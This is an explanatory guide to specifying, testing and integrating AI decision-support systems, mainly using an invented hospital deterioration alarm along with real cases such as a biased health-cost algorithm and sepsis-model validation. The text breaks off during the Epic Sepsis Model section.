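# Bringing an AI decision-support system into an organisation: specification, testing, integration, maintenance and shutdown

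## What is an AI decision-support system, and who brings it into use?

An AI decision-support system is software with a learned model (a set of calculations that a computer has fitted to past data) that gives people analysis, warnings or recommendations, while a person or a body still makes the decision. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, which helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The clinician sees a risk estimate and decides what, if anything, to do about it.

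Definitions of AI often include more than decision support. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, counts any system that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". One of its examples supports decisions by predicting the risk of patients in an emergency room, so that staff can decide whom to see first. Another controls traffic signals without anyone making a decision, which is automation. The same model could serve either purpose. A hospital can show a risk score to a doctor or use it to control a drug pump directly. The two uses differ in their decision chain, the sequence of people, records and systems through which information becomes a decision and then an action.

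Systems also differ in how much of the analysis they do. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) distinguishes three levels of military analysis. At the lowest, software spots enemy vehicles in an image, a job for junior staff. At the middle level, it looks for patterns in enemy movements or communications, as trained analysts do. At the highest, it does the work of senior analysts, using a broad range of data to produce likely scenarios and perhaps recommend courses of action, so much of the reasoning is done before a person sees any output.

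Short deadlines make it harder to distinguish decision support from automation. For example, a hospital nurse may get an alarm for a patient who looked well an hour ago. If she has ten minutes, she can take the patient's pulse, read the chart and decide whether to wake a doctor. If three alarms arrive together, she will probably start with the patient the software ranks highest. In practice, the software has then set the order in which she sees the patients, even though the decision is formally hers.

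In another example, a government committee receives a one-page intelligence summary that software has produced from several thousand intercepted messages. The summary's conclusion is that a neighbouring country is preparing an attack. With a day to spare, analysts could search the original messages for evidence against this, but with only fifteen minutes the committee can discuss only the page, and anything the software left out cannot affect the result. The committee is in a worse position than the nurse, who can at least look at her patient.

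ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) describes in general terms the risk that systems making complex decisions quickly may replace steps people used to carry out. For human sign-off to be meaningful, the person signing needs time, information other than the system's output, and the authority to reject that output. If any of these is missing, the system is closer to automation than the term "decision support" suggests.

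### Developers, integrators and users

Müller and colleagues sort the people around such a system into three groups. The developer builds and trains the model. The user receives the output and decides or acts on it. The integrator connects the model to an organisation's data, procedures and people, and mediates between the other two. In a hospital, a software company might be the developer and the nurses and doctors the users, while the hospital's own informatics staff link the model to the patient records, settle whose phone rings when an alarm goes off, and teach the wards how to read the score. These are roles rather than job titles, and one organisation can hold all three. (The law divides people up differently: the EU's AI Act speaks mainly of providers and deployers.)

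The integrator's work is treated as a separate role partly because developers and users know different things. In the military case, developers have technical training but often little or no experience of politics or military activity. The users are politicians, analysts and senior officers, mostly with a background in the humanities, social sciences or law, and they seldom understand in depth how the model works. Somebody has to understand both groups well enough to tell developers what users will do with the output, and to tell users what they cannot rely on the output for. Unlike an ordinary systems engineer, who coordinates teams of engineers, an integrator mediates between engineers and non-engineers who may outrank everyone else involved.

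Naval aviation illustrates the task. Warships had existed for centuries and fixed-wing aircraft since 1903, but the first aeroplane did not take off from a stationary ship until 1910, or land on a moving one until 1917. Regular landings required further inventions such as arrestor gear, ropes that catch an aircraft and stop it within the length of a deck. Ships and aircraft already worked separately, but it was hard to combine them and to satisfy aircraft engineers, pilots and captains, who all wanted different things.

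According to Müller and colleagues, integrators go unnoticed because their work is invisible when done well. When something goes wrong, people blame "design faults" or "user error", and neither term covers a mistake made between design and use. Suppose a hospital's alarm is accurate and its nurses are competent, but the alarm goes to a phone that nobody carries at night. An inquiry that looks only at the model and the nurses may miss the cause. Official documents also give integration little attention. The published summary of NATO's AI strategy refers throughout to developing and using AI, but mentions integration only when discussing whether systems can operate together.

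Another difficulty is that some integrators are permanent staff in a central office, while others are outside consultants on short contracts. A consultant who tells a minister that the system is unfit for its purpose risks being overruled or losing the contract, and may prefer to keep quiet.

Müller and colleagues base all of this on history and professional experience. They did not examine a sample of failed projects to count how many failures began with integration, so the size of the problem is still unknown. They make a much stronger case that the role exists and that somebody must fill it.

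### What coal mines have to do with it

The three roles are based on an older idea, the sociotechnical system, in which people and equipment produce results together, so the results depend on how well the two fit. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, developed the idea in a 1951 study of British coal mining.

The coal industry had better equipment, higher wages and better amenities than before, yet productivity was low and men were leaving the pits. Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, describe how Trist and Bamforth interviewed twenty miners at length, along with people in management and training. Before mechanisation, small groups had handled the whole cycle of work at the coal face and supervised themselves. The large cutting machines of the mechanised "longwall" method changed the social life of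 the mine in ways nobody had planned. Each man now had a single task, and a new layer of supervisors had to coordinate the work.

The outcome could have been different. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that Bamforth, a former miner, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that the men on one seam had returned to self-managing groups, now with more machinery than in the past. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high.

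A later study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, measured this contrast at two coal faces in the same seam with the same cutting technology. On one, management had divided 38 men into 14 groups, each paid separately for its own task. On the other, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through the jobs and shared one pay packet equally. The separately paid groups made extra work for each other, which took up about a quarter of all time at that face. Cuttermen, for example, were paid by the yards they cut and did not care if they left coal for the next group to dig out. Adjusted for its poorer haulage, the divided face produced 78% of its estimated potential output, while the single team's face produced 95%. Absence was 20% at the divided face and 8.2% at the other.

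The researchers compared only one face of each kind, and they claim to have established the direction of the effect, not its size. The single team also had a different pay scheme and had chosen its own members, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the organisation of the work contributed by itself. But machinery alone can't account for the gap, since the cutting technology was the same on both faces.

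Walker and colleagues conclude from this research that improving only the technical half of a system tends to multiply unplanned interactions, including harmful ones, so designers should improve the technical and social halves together ("joint optimisation"). Walker and colleagues apply this principle to military command, and Trist had already called hospitals inherently sociotechnical. The principle also applies readily to AI warning systems. A hospital that buys a better model without changing its night staffing still changes the night staff's work, even if unintentionally.

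### From first talks to shutdown

Integration starts long before there is a model to install, because the social side of the system takes shape along with the technical side. Müller and colleagues describe a common sequence. Political and military leaders first discuss a problem that technology might solve. Developers, integrators and users then draw up the specification, an agreed statement of what the system is for, where people may use it, how well it must perform and when it must stop. Ideally, integrators take part from the start. They keep expectations realistic, for example about whether the system can run at all in a place with few resources, and give developers the background they need to choose a suitable model.

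The next stage is data and development, in which users, integrators, developers and the intelligence services work together so that the model learns from relevant, well-kept data. The model is then rigorously tested, and the developers use the results to correct it.

Once the model has passed testing, integrators fit it into the decision-making structure. They check that it complements what analysts and other sources already supply, without introducing new flaws into the process. Users learn how the system works and how to interpret its results, and their feedback leads to further changes. After launch, the work shifts to maintenance, updates and plans for shutting the system down in an emergency. These plans matter most when the system feeds several other processes, because a fault can then cause a cascading failure, in which one part fails and brings down the parts that depend on it.

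Müller and colleagues wrote this sequence for one unusual setting, the decision whether to go to war. They call it a best-practice example, so it isn't evidence that armies usually proceed this way, let alone hospitals or power companies. They supplement it with ten "pillars", or headings for questions that each of the three groups should ask.

General standards divide the same work into smaller parts. The standard from ISO/IEC, two bodies that publish international technical standards, lists 33 processes, many of them common to any software project, such as planning, quality assurance and risk management. Its technical processes run from the analysis of needs through data engineering, integration and validation (gathering evidence that the system does its intended job in its intended setting) to operation, maintenance and disposal. Müller and colleagues' sequence ends with maintenance and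 emergency shutdown and does not include disposal. The standard does not prescribe a particular life cycle, so organisations may arrange the processes to suit their project.

In practice, developers return to earlier stages, and ISO/IEC give two main reasons. The first is drift, a change after launch in the data or in what they mean that makes the model less accurate. If a hospital opens a stroke unit, its patients no longer resemble those in the training data. If its doctors change their rules for moving patients to intensive care, a model that learned to predict such transfers now predicts something slightly different. After either change, the developers may have to return to the data and training stages. The second reason is that people learn what they want from the system by using it. Unforeseen situations arise, and the requirements change. According to the standard, traditional software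 projects start from fixed and well-defined requirements.

Teams should address hard questions early, even if they can return to earlier stages later. Kaas and colleagues make this argument about fairness. They say that teams that first check for it just before launch, when the design is already settled, often treat the symptoms of unfairness rather than its causes.

### A hospital with 10,000 patients

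An invented example makes the basic measures easier to follow. A hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, and 500 of them deteriorate, meaning that they become dangerously ill during their stay. The hospital installs a model that gives each patient a risk score. When the score passes a fixed level, the threshold, the system raises an alarm. For simplicity, let each patient set off one alarm at most. The year then looks like this:

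| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Patient stays stable | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The 100 patients who deteriorated without an alarm are missed cases, and the 950 who had an alarm but stayed stable are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the system flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%.

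The system catches four-fifths of the deteriorating patients, but about seven in ten of its alarms are false because stable patients are so numerous. Only one in ten stable patients sets off an alarm, but that makes 950 false alarms from 9,500 stable patients, against 400 correct alarms from the 500 who are deteriorating. If deterioration were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false. With 100 deteriorating patients instead of 500, and the same error rates, the system would catch 80 and raise 990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right.

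Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The system classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 patients correctly (89.5%), but a useless system that never raised an alarm would classify 9,500 correctly.

Someone has to choose the threshold. Suppose that a lower one would catch 450 deteriorating patients a year but raise 1,900 false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, while positive predictive value would fall to about 19%. The hospital would get more than six alarms a day instead of three or four, with roughly one correct in either case. Whether catching 50 more patients a year justifies 950 more unnecessary trips to a bedside depends on how much staff time each trip takes, what else the nurses would have been doing, and how much an early warning helps the patient, none of which can be read from the model's output.

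## How do developers, integrators and users agree on what the system must do?

Hospital staff can't sensibly choose the alarm threshold until they have settled other parts of the specification, including who will answer an alarm, what that person can do for the patient, and which patients the system covers. No single group knows enough to settle all of these. Nurses know what happens on a ward at night, developers know what a model can predict from the records, and integrators know which readings reach the hospital's computers and how late they arrive.

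### Nine items to agree on

A specification for the invented hospital might look like this. All the figures are illustrative.

| Item | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to be supported | Which patient the ward nurse examines next, and whether she calls a doctor | Users |
| Intended and excluded uses | Adults on general wards; not children, and not decisions about sending patients home | Users; developers add any group missing from the training data |
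| Operating conditions | Nurses take readings at least every four hours; each ward has a working phone | Integrators, after checking with users |
| Data sources | Pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, laboratory results | Developers list what the model needs; integrators find out what exists |
| Form and timing of output | One alarm on the nurse's phone within five minutes of a new reading, with the readings behind it | Users; integrators check that it is feasible |
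| Required performance | Sensitivity of at least 75%; at least 25% of alarms correct | Users state the need; developers state what they can achieve |
| Tolerable errors | One missed case counts as much as nine false alarms | Users and hospital management |
| Stop criteria | Staff switch the system off if sensitivity falls below 65% over three months | All three groups |
| Fallback | Nurses return to a paper score and fixed rounds | Integrators write the procedure; users rehearse it |

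The first item is easy to leave vague, for example by writing "predict deterioration", which describes a calculation, instead of "help the nurse choose whom to examine next", which describes a decision. Most of the other lines depend on that decision. A doctor planning tomorrow's intensive care beds would need a forecast a day ahead and could read a full page about each patient, while the nurse needs a few words on a phone.

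Excluded uses are on the list because people find new uses for a score once it is on the screen. A manager who is short of beds may start sending home the patients with the lowest scores, although nobody has tested the model for that purpose.

Published templates overlap with this list but don't cover all of it. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a one-page charter for AI agents in small and medium-sized companies. The charter covers purpose, users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, success measures and a shutdown procedure. It also names a human owner, which the hospital would do well to add. Koch and Wellbrock derive the charter from existing literature and have no field data on whether it helps.

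Gill (2025), in *Agile System Development Lifecycle for AI Systems*, starts from the decision and the person who makes it. For an example insurer with two million home insurance customers, he then lists the business problem, budget, time and team. This opening list does not cover tolerable errors or stopping the system, so a hospital using only this list would have to add both.

### How many false alarms is a missed case worth?

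The line on tolerable errors determines the threshold. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of deteriorating. If the system raises an alarm, it will be a false one with probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost of the alarm is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If the system stays silent, the average cost is *p* × C_missed. An alarm is worth raising when silence would cost at least as much:

*p* × C_missed ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_false

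which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients who each have a 10% risk, one will deteriorate on average. Raising the alarm for all ten means nine false alarms, which together are as bad as the one missed case, so at 10% risk raising the alarm and not raising it are equally good choices.

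The lower threshold would catch 50 more patients a year but raise 950 more false alarms. Only 5% of those 1,000 extra alarms would be right, which is below 10%, so the hospital should keep its present threshold. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as nine, the present threshold causes 950 + 9 × 100 = 1,850 units a year, and the lower one would cause 1,900 + 9 × 50 = 2,350. The lower threshold would be better only if a missed case were more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

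Few nurses could say offhand that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It is easier to ask how many unnecessary trips to a bedside they would accept to catch one more patient. The answer should come from clinicians and hospital management, because the developers don't bear the consequences of either error. It also depends on how treatable the condition is. C_missed is the harm that an alarm would have prevented, so it is small if doctors can do little for the condition, however ill the patient becomes.

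The formula has two weak points. It needs scores that match the actual risk, so that about one in ten patients with a score of 10% deteriorates, and many models don't produce such scores. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, though by the sixth in one night a nurse may have stopped taking them seriously. A hospital can allow for this by limiting the number of alarms per shift.

### Hazards that accuracy does not remove

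Error costs cover cases where the model is wrong about a patient. Patients can also be harmed when the model is right, and a hazard analysis looks for ways this could happen. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can occur even when every component works as intended.

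The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is death or lasting harm to a patient because of late treatment. One hazard is that a deteriorating patient goes unexamined for more than half an hour. Another is that a nurse leaves a sick patient to attend to a healthy one.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The system sends an alarm to the nurse, who examines the patient and may call a doctor. The doctor may then change the treatment. New readings go into the patient record, and the model uses them to calculate the next score.

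The team then takes each instruction in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe: by not coming, by coming when it shouldn't, by coming at the wrong time, or by stopping too soon or lasting too long. Finally it looks for causes and writes a requirement against each. For the alarm, the result might be:

| How the alarm is unsafe | Possible cause | Line to add to the specification |
|---|---|---|
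| It does not come | A nurse writes readings on paper and types them in at the end of the shift | After four hours without readings, the screen shows "no current score" |
| It comes for a stable patient | A sensor has slipped off a finger | A sudden change needs a second reading before the alarm |
| It comes too late | The laboratory sends its results in hourly batches | The laboratory sends urgent results at once |
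| It stops too soon | A nurse silences it and another patient then calls her away | It returns after 15 minutes unless someone records an examination |

In all four rows, the model calculates correctly from the data it has. Testing its accuracy on old patient records would probably reveal none of these faults, because the records contain the readings but not the delay before they arrived.

STPA doesn't show how likely each failure is, and its list of failures depends on who takes part. A group of developers and daytime managers might never learn that the night staff write readings on paper, so the hospital should invite a night nurse.

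### Choosing what to predict

The threshold formula assumes that *p* is the probability of the outcome people care about. Often the records don't contain that outcome, so developers train the model on a substitute, and a poor substitute can spoil a system that passes all its other tests.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and target for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and the system prompted doctors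 to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm's purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm didn't use race as an input.

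Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health instead of their costs. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A model that predicted cost correctly therefore underestimated their needs. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

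They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, with different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

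Doctors made the final decision on many of these patients but corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cost was an understandable target because the programme was partly meant to save money, cost data are plentiful, and the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind had been judged on how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also a substitute for health, since it counts only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the finding doesn't depend on diagnoses alone. The detailed figures come from one hospital, and other hospitals might find a larger or smaller gap.

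The choice of target also affects which data the model should receive. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding data can make a model worse when its target is a substitute for the real outcome. The paper compares two models trained on a synthetic version of the same patient data to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details. The other had only the 128 that described current health, yet it found more patients with serious needs at every programme size, and more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but it can make the model worse at identifying need. If the substitute differs from the real outcome only by random error, more data do help.

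*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that there were gaps in knowledge at three levels: data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect cost, compliance staff may not have known how to check for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment in the past. This reading of the case is plausible, but it is not evidence of what those people knew.

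The hospital with the deterioration alarm could make a similar mistake. Its records have no column for "became dangerously ill", so developers might use "moved to intensive care" instead. On nights when intensive care is full, very sick patients stay on the ward, so the model would be trained on data that counts them as stable. The developers will find this out only if somebody asks the nurses and bed managers, who already know it.

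### Which group is weak at what?

Müller and colleagues tabulate such differences in knowledge. For each of their ten pillars, they put a version of the same question to developers, integrators and users, and rate each group at one of three levels. A group at the lowest level generally lacks awareness and knows enough only for very simple problems. The right-hand column below shows which groups they rate at this level.

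| Pillar | What it asks, in short | Rated weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initialisation | Should we build, integrate or use this at all? | Developers |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Do we know enough about the setting, and about our own biases? | Developers |
| 3. Handling data (for users, outputs) | Did we obtain the data properly? Can we understand the results? | Users |
| 4. Data manipulation and inference | Can we process the data, or act on the results, correctly? | Users |
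| 5. Interpretation of the problem | What is the system optimising, and is that what we want? | Users |
| 6. Communication and documentation | Do we record our work and tell those who need to know? | None |
| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | Could anyone show that the output is wrong? Does the system affect its own future data? | Developers |
| 8. Explainability and safe AI | Can people understand the output, and does someone monitor the system? | None |
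| 9. Technical artefacts have politics | What political effects does the system have, and why should anyone trust it? | Developers |
| 10. Emergency response | What do we do when things go wrong? | Developers and integrators |

Developers and users are weak on different pillars, which supports the case for bringing them together. Users are weak on the fifth pillar, which covers the mistake in the health cost case, so they may accept a target that doesn't match their purpose. Developers know exactly what the model optimises, but they are weak on the second pillar, so they may not know enough about the setting to see why the target matters.

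Integrators are weak only on the tenth pillar, and developers are weak on it too. Users do better, but they have to explain what they would do if the AI disagreed with an overwhelming consensus in their team, whereas developers and integrators have to explain how they would respond to a malfunction or other trouble. The table is therefore no evidence that any group is good at planning for a breakdown. A hospital should expect its first draft of the stop criteria and fallback to be poor, and should rehearse both.

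The authors based the ratings on their experience of working with and advising mathematicians and AI experts, which probably taught them more about developers than about ministers and generals. They didn't measure anyone's competence. One rating is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their article. They don't place users at the lowest level on the first pillar, which covers why users want the system, yet they write elsewhere that leaders deciding on war often don't know precisely what they want from it. The table is useful for preparing a meeting, but an organisation should check the ratings against its own people.

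### Advice that nobody can check

Developers have too little data to train a system that advises a government on whether to go to war. A hospital has thousands of deteriorating patients a year and learns within days which ones they were, whereas a government has far fewer cases and waits longer for outcomes. Müller and colleagues point out that each decision to go to war usually concerns a new enemy, and that a war involves only one decision to start it but many decisions to use force once it is under way. Old cases may therefore not resemble the next one. Developers also don't understand how leaders reach these decisions well enough to write rules instead.

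No one can check the advice afterwards either. Suppose the software classifies troop movements as preparation for an attack, and the government strikes first. Nobody will know whether the attack would have come. The specification's "required performance" line can't contain a success rate for such advice, because no one could calculate it.

Müller and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where users know they want to send secret messages and can tell the system has failed when an enemy reads one and acts on it. Their own example suggests that even this kind of failure is hard to notice in practice. In 1942 American codebreakers learned that Japan planned to attack Midway, partly because the Japanese kept using the same codeword for the place. The following year the Japanese still trusted their codes enough to transmit Admiral Yamamoto's flight itinerary, and American aircraft shot him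 down. If users can miss a failure like this, they have little chance of noticing that a political forecast was wrong.

Testing with users is also difficult because there may be only a few people who decide on war, and they take their experience with them when they leave office. A company, by contrast, can compare two versions of a screen by showing them to thousands of customers.

One partial answer is to specify the parts of the advice that can be checked. The committee's one-page summary, for example, says that a neighbouring country is preparing an attack. That conclusion rests on smaller claims, such as that forty tanks have arrived at a railway station or that a brigade will move within three days. Analysts can check both, so the specification can set a required accuracy for claims like these. It can also require the summary to link each claim to its source and include the best evidence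 against the conclusion, and it can forbid the software to recommend an action.

These requirements would make errors easier to find, but they can't validate the conclusion. An army on exercise may move the same tanks to the same station as an army about to invade. The specification should state that nobody has tested the system's judgement of intentions, so that users don't trust that judgement just because the system has been accurate about tanks.

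### What to fix early and what to leave open

An experiment by the US Army's Battle Command Battle Lab supports the ISO/IEC view that people learn what they want from a system by using it. In *AI on the Battlefield*, Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) describe a planning aid that worked out the details of a brigade's rough plan, which officers entered partly by sketching. They report that the aid could save a great deal of time and judge the technology ready for use in the near future.

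But the officers didn't like entering plans the way the system's designers had intended. Müller and colleagues quote a later article on the experiment, *Incorporating AI into Military Decision Making* by Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2003), which reports that users kept asking for "one simple way to enter the statement" and avoided the richer method on offer. The designers had made the method complex because, with less detail, more of the plan rests on guesswork. In such a case, the integrator has to find out how much detail the officers will enter and whether the resulting plans are good enough. The system used older planning and scheduling techniques rather than a large learned model, but the disagreement was about the input form and could easily happen today.

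Gill argues more broadly for short rounds of work, usually of one to four weeks, with early prototypes of the difficult parts. He cites a report that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology projects, and lists misunderstanding of the problem among the causes. The figure depends heavily on what counts as failure. A team can still misunderstand the problem when working in short rounds, but prototypes give users something specific to object to.

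Suppliers like flexibility as well. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about working for the US Department of Defense. He concludes that collaborative contracts with room for revision attract these firms more than fixed requirements do. This is good evidence about what attracts suppliers, but firms have a commercial reason to prefer requirements that can change, and the study doesn't show that the resulting systems work better.

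The best argument for settling some requirements early is that the project team may otherwise lower them to match what it has built. Suppose the hospital asked for 25% of alarms to be correct and the finished system manages 15%. If the requirement is still open after months of work that nobody wants to discard, the team can change it to 15% and declare success, and the nurses get the extra false alarms. The same pressure applies to stop criteria and to the contract terms for leaving a supplier, which are much easier to negotiate before the hospital depends on the system.

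Before anyone sees test results, the hospital should settle which decision the system will support, which uses are excluded, how well it must perform, which errors are tolerable, the criteria for stopping and the fallback. Any later change should require a written reason and the agreement of all three groups, including the people who will answer the alarms. The wording of an alarm, the layout of the screen and the choice of phone can wait until nurses have tried a prototype.

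Choosing the target well requires some data, but changing it late means training the model again. A small trial may be enough to choose it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a study that returns to the health cost case, compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three. Similarly, the hospital could ask nurses and doctors to read the notes from a few hundred old cases and mark which patients had really been in danger, then check which column in the records best matches their judgments.

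## How is the model trained, and what must tests show before anyone relies on it?

Developers train a model on past cases, which they can usually copy from the hospital's computers. The files don't show which patients are missing, how staff arrived at the recorded outcome, or when each entry became visible on the ward. Users and integrators have to supply that knowledge. If developers don't have it, a model can do well on every test that uses the same files and still fail on the ward.

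### What the records leave out

Suppose the surgical wards switched to electronic records five years ago and the medical wards only last spring. The developers would receive plenty of data, but almost none of it would cover pneumonia in winter. An integrator who worked on the switch would know this. The hospital could then wait for a winter of data from the medical wards, or exclude those wards from the intended use until it has that data.

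Each past case also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Even when everyone agrees on a sensible target, somebody has to define when it has happened. For example, many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, learn from a research definition called Sepsis-3. In practice, it counts patients as septic when staff have ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patients' organs are getting worse. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore enters the training data as a patient without sepsis.

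The definition can also put the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that gave a warning four hours before that onset would look useful in a test, but its alarm would come three hours after the average clinician wanted to start antibiotics. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

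### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that nobody would have when making the prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, demonstrated this with records of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained three models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, which hospitals use for billing and finalise only after the patient has left.

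The models had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of about 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the codes that influenced the scores most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A doctor who admits a patient with stomach pain on Monday has no code for a cardiac arrest that happens on Thursday, so the models would be useless on the ward.

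Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this hospital's public database. Of the 92 that predicted something during a patient's stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from the same stay, although the database's documentation warns against it. The review doesn't show how common the mistake is with private data, which outsiders can't check.

Careful developers make such mistakes too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study of deaths in intensive care, reports that the developers audited an earlier version of their model and found they had given it each patient's total length of stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. They removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

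The remedy, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), is to reconstruct and freeze the data that was visible at the time of each prediction. To determine what was visible, Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each entry. If a nurse takes blood at 8:00 and the result arrives at 10:40, a test of the 9:00 score must exclude the result, even if the record dates it to 8:00. Integrators are most likely to know what each timestamp means.

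Developers must also keep training and test cases separate. They fit the model on a training set, choose its settings and threshold on a tuning set, and measure its performance on a test set, which they should use only once. Suppose they try 50 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on a test set with 100 deteriorating patients. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 89% by chance, and developers who report it will overstate that version's sensitivity by about nine percentage points.

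How the cases are divided between training and testing also matters. If one patient's six admissions are spread over both sets, the model may do well on the test partly because it has already learned from that patient. Ramadan and colleagues therefore removed from their tuning and test sets anyone who also appeared in training. They also split the admissions by date, which is closer to real use, where the model always learns from earlier patients and scores later ones.

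### A good ranking can come with wrong probabilities

AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. The threshold formula depends on calibration, or how closely scores match actual risk, which AUROC does not measure. If the developers halved every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a real risk of 16% would score 8%, and no alarm would sound at the hospital's 10% threshold.

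A hospital can often correct a model's calibration with its own records. If 48 of 400 past patients with scores between 20 and 30 deteriorated, a score in that range means a risk of about 12% at that hospital. Recalibration doesn't improve a poor ranking, because it changes the risk assigned to each score but leaves the patients in the same order.

Some products give scores that aren't meant to be read as probabilities. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American warning system, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that a higher score means a higher risk, but the score isn't an absolute probability. A nurse who reads a score of 25 as a 25% risk is probably mistaken.

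### The same model in a hospital with healthier patients

Suppose a second hospital also admits 10,000 patients a year and installs the deterioration alarm, but only 2% of its patients deteriorate, compared with 5% at the first. The model's sensitivity is still 80%, and its specificity, the share of stable patients who set off no alarm, is still 90%.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
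| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 950 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 14% |

The general formula, with *d* for the share of patients who deteriorate, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *d*) / (sensitivity × *d* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *d*))

The specification required at least 25% of alarms to be correct, so the system passes in the first hospital and fails in the second. To reach 25% there without missing more patients, it would have to raise no more than 480 false alarms, a specificity of about 95%.

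The probabilities also become inaccurate. If the two hospitals differ only in how many patients deteriorate, a score of 10% means a real risk of 10% in the first hospital but only about 4% in the second. To trigger the alarm at a real risk of 10%, the second hospital would have to set the threshold at a score of about 22%.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, because some have sicker patients or take measurements more often. These differences are hard to calculate in advance, so each hospital has to test the model on its own patients.

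### What happened with the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes medical record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. External validation means testing a model on patients outside the data its developers used. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, with a score every 15 minutes. The researchers compared the scores with their own definition of sepsis, which combined official surveillance criteria, diagnosis codes and clinical signs.

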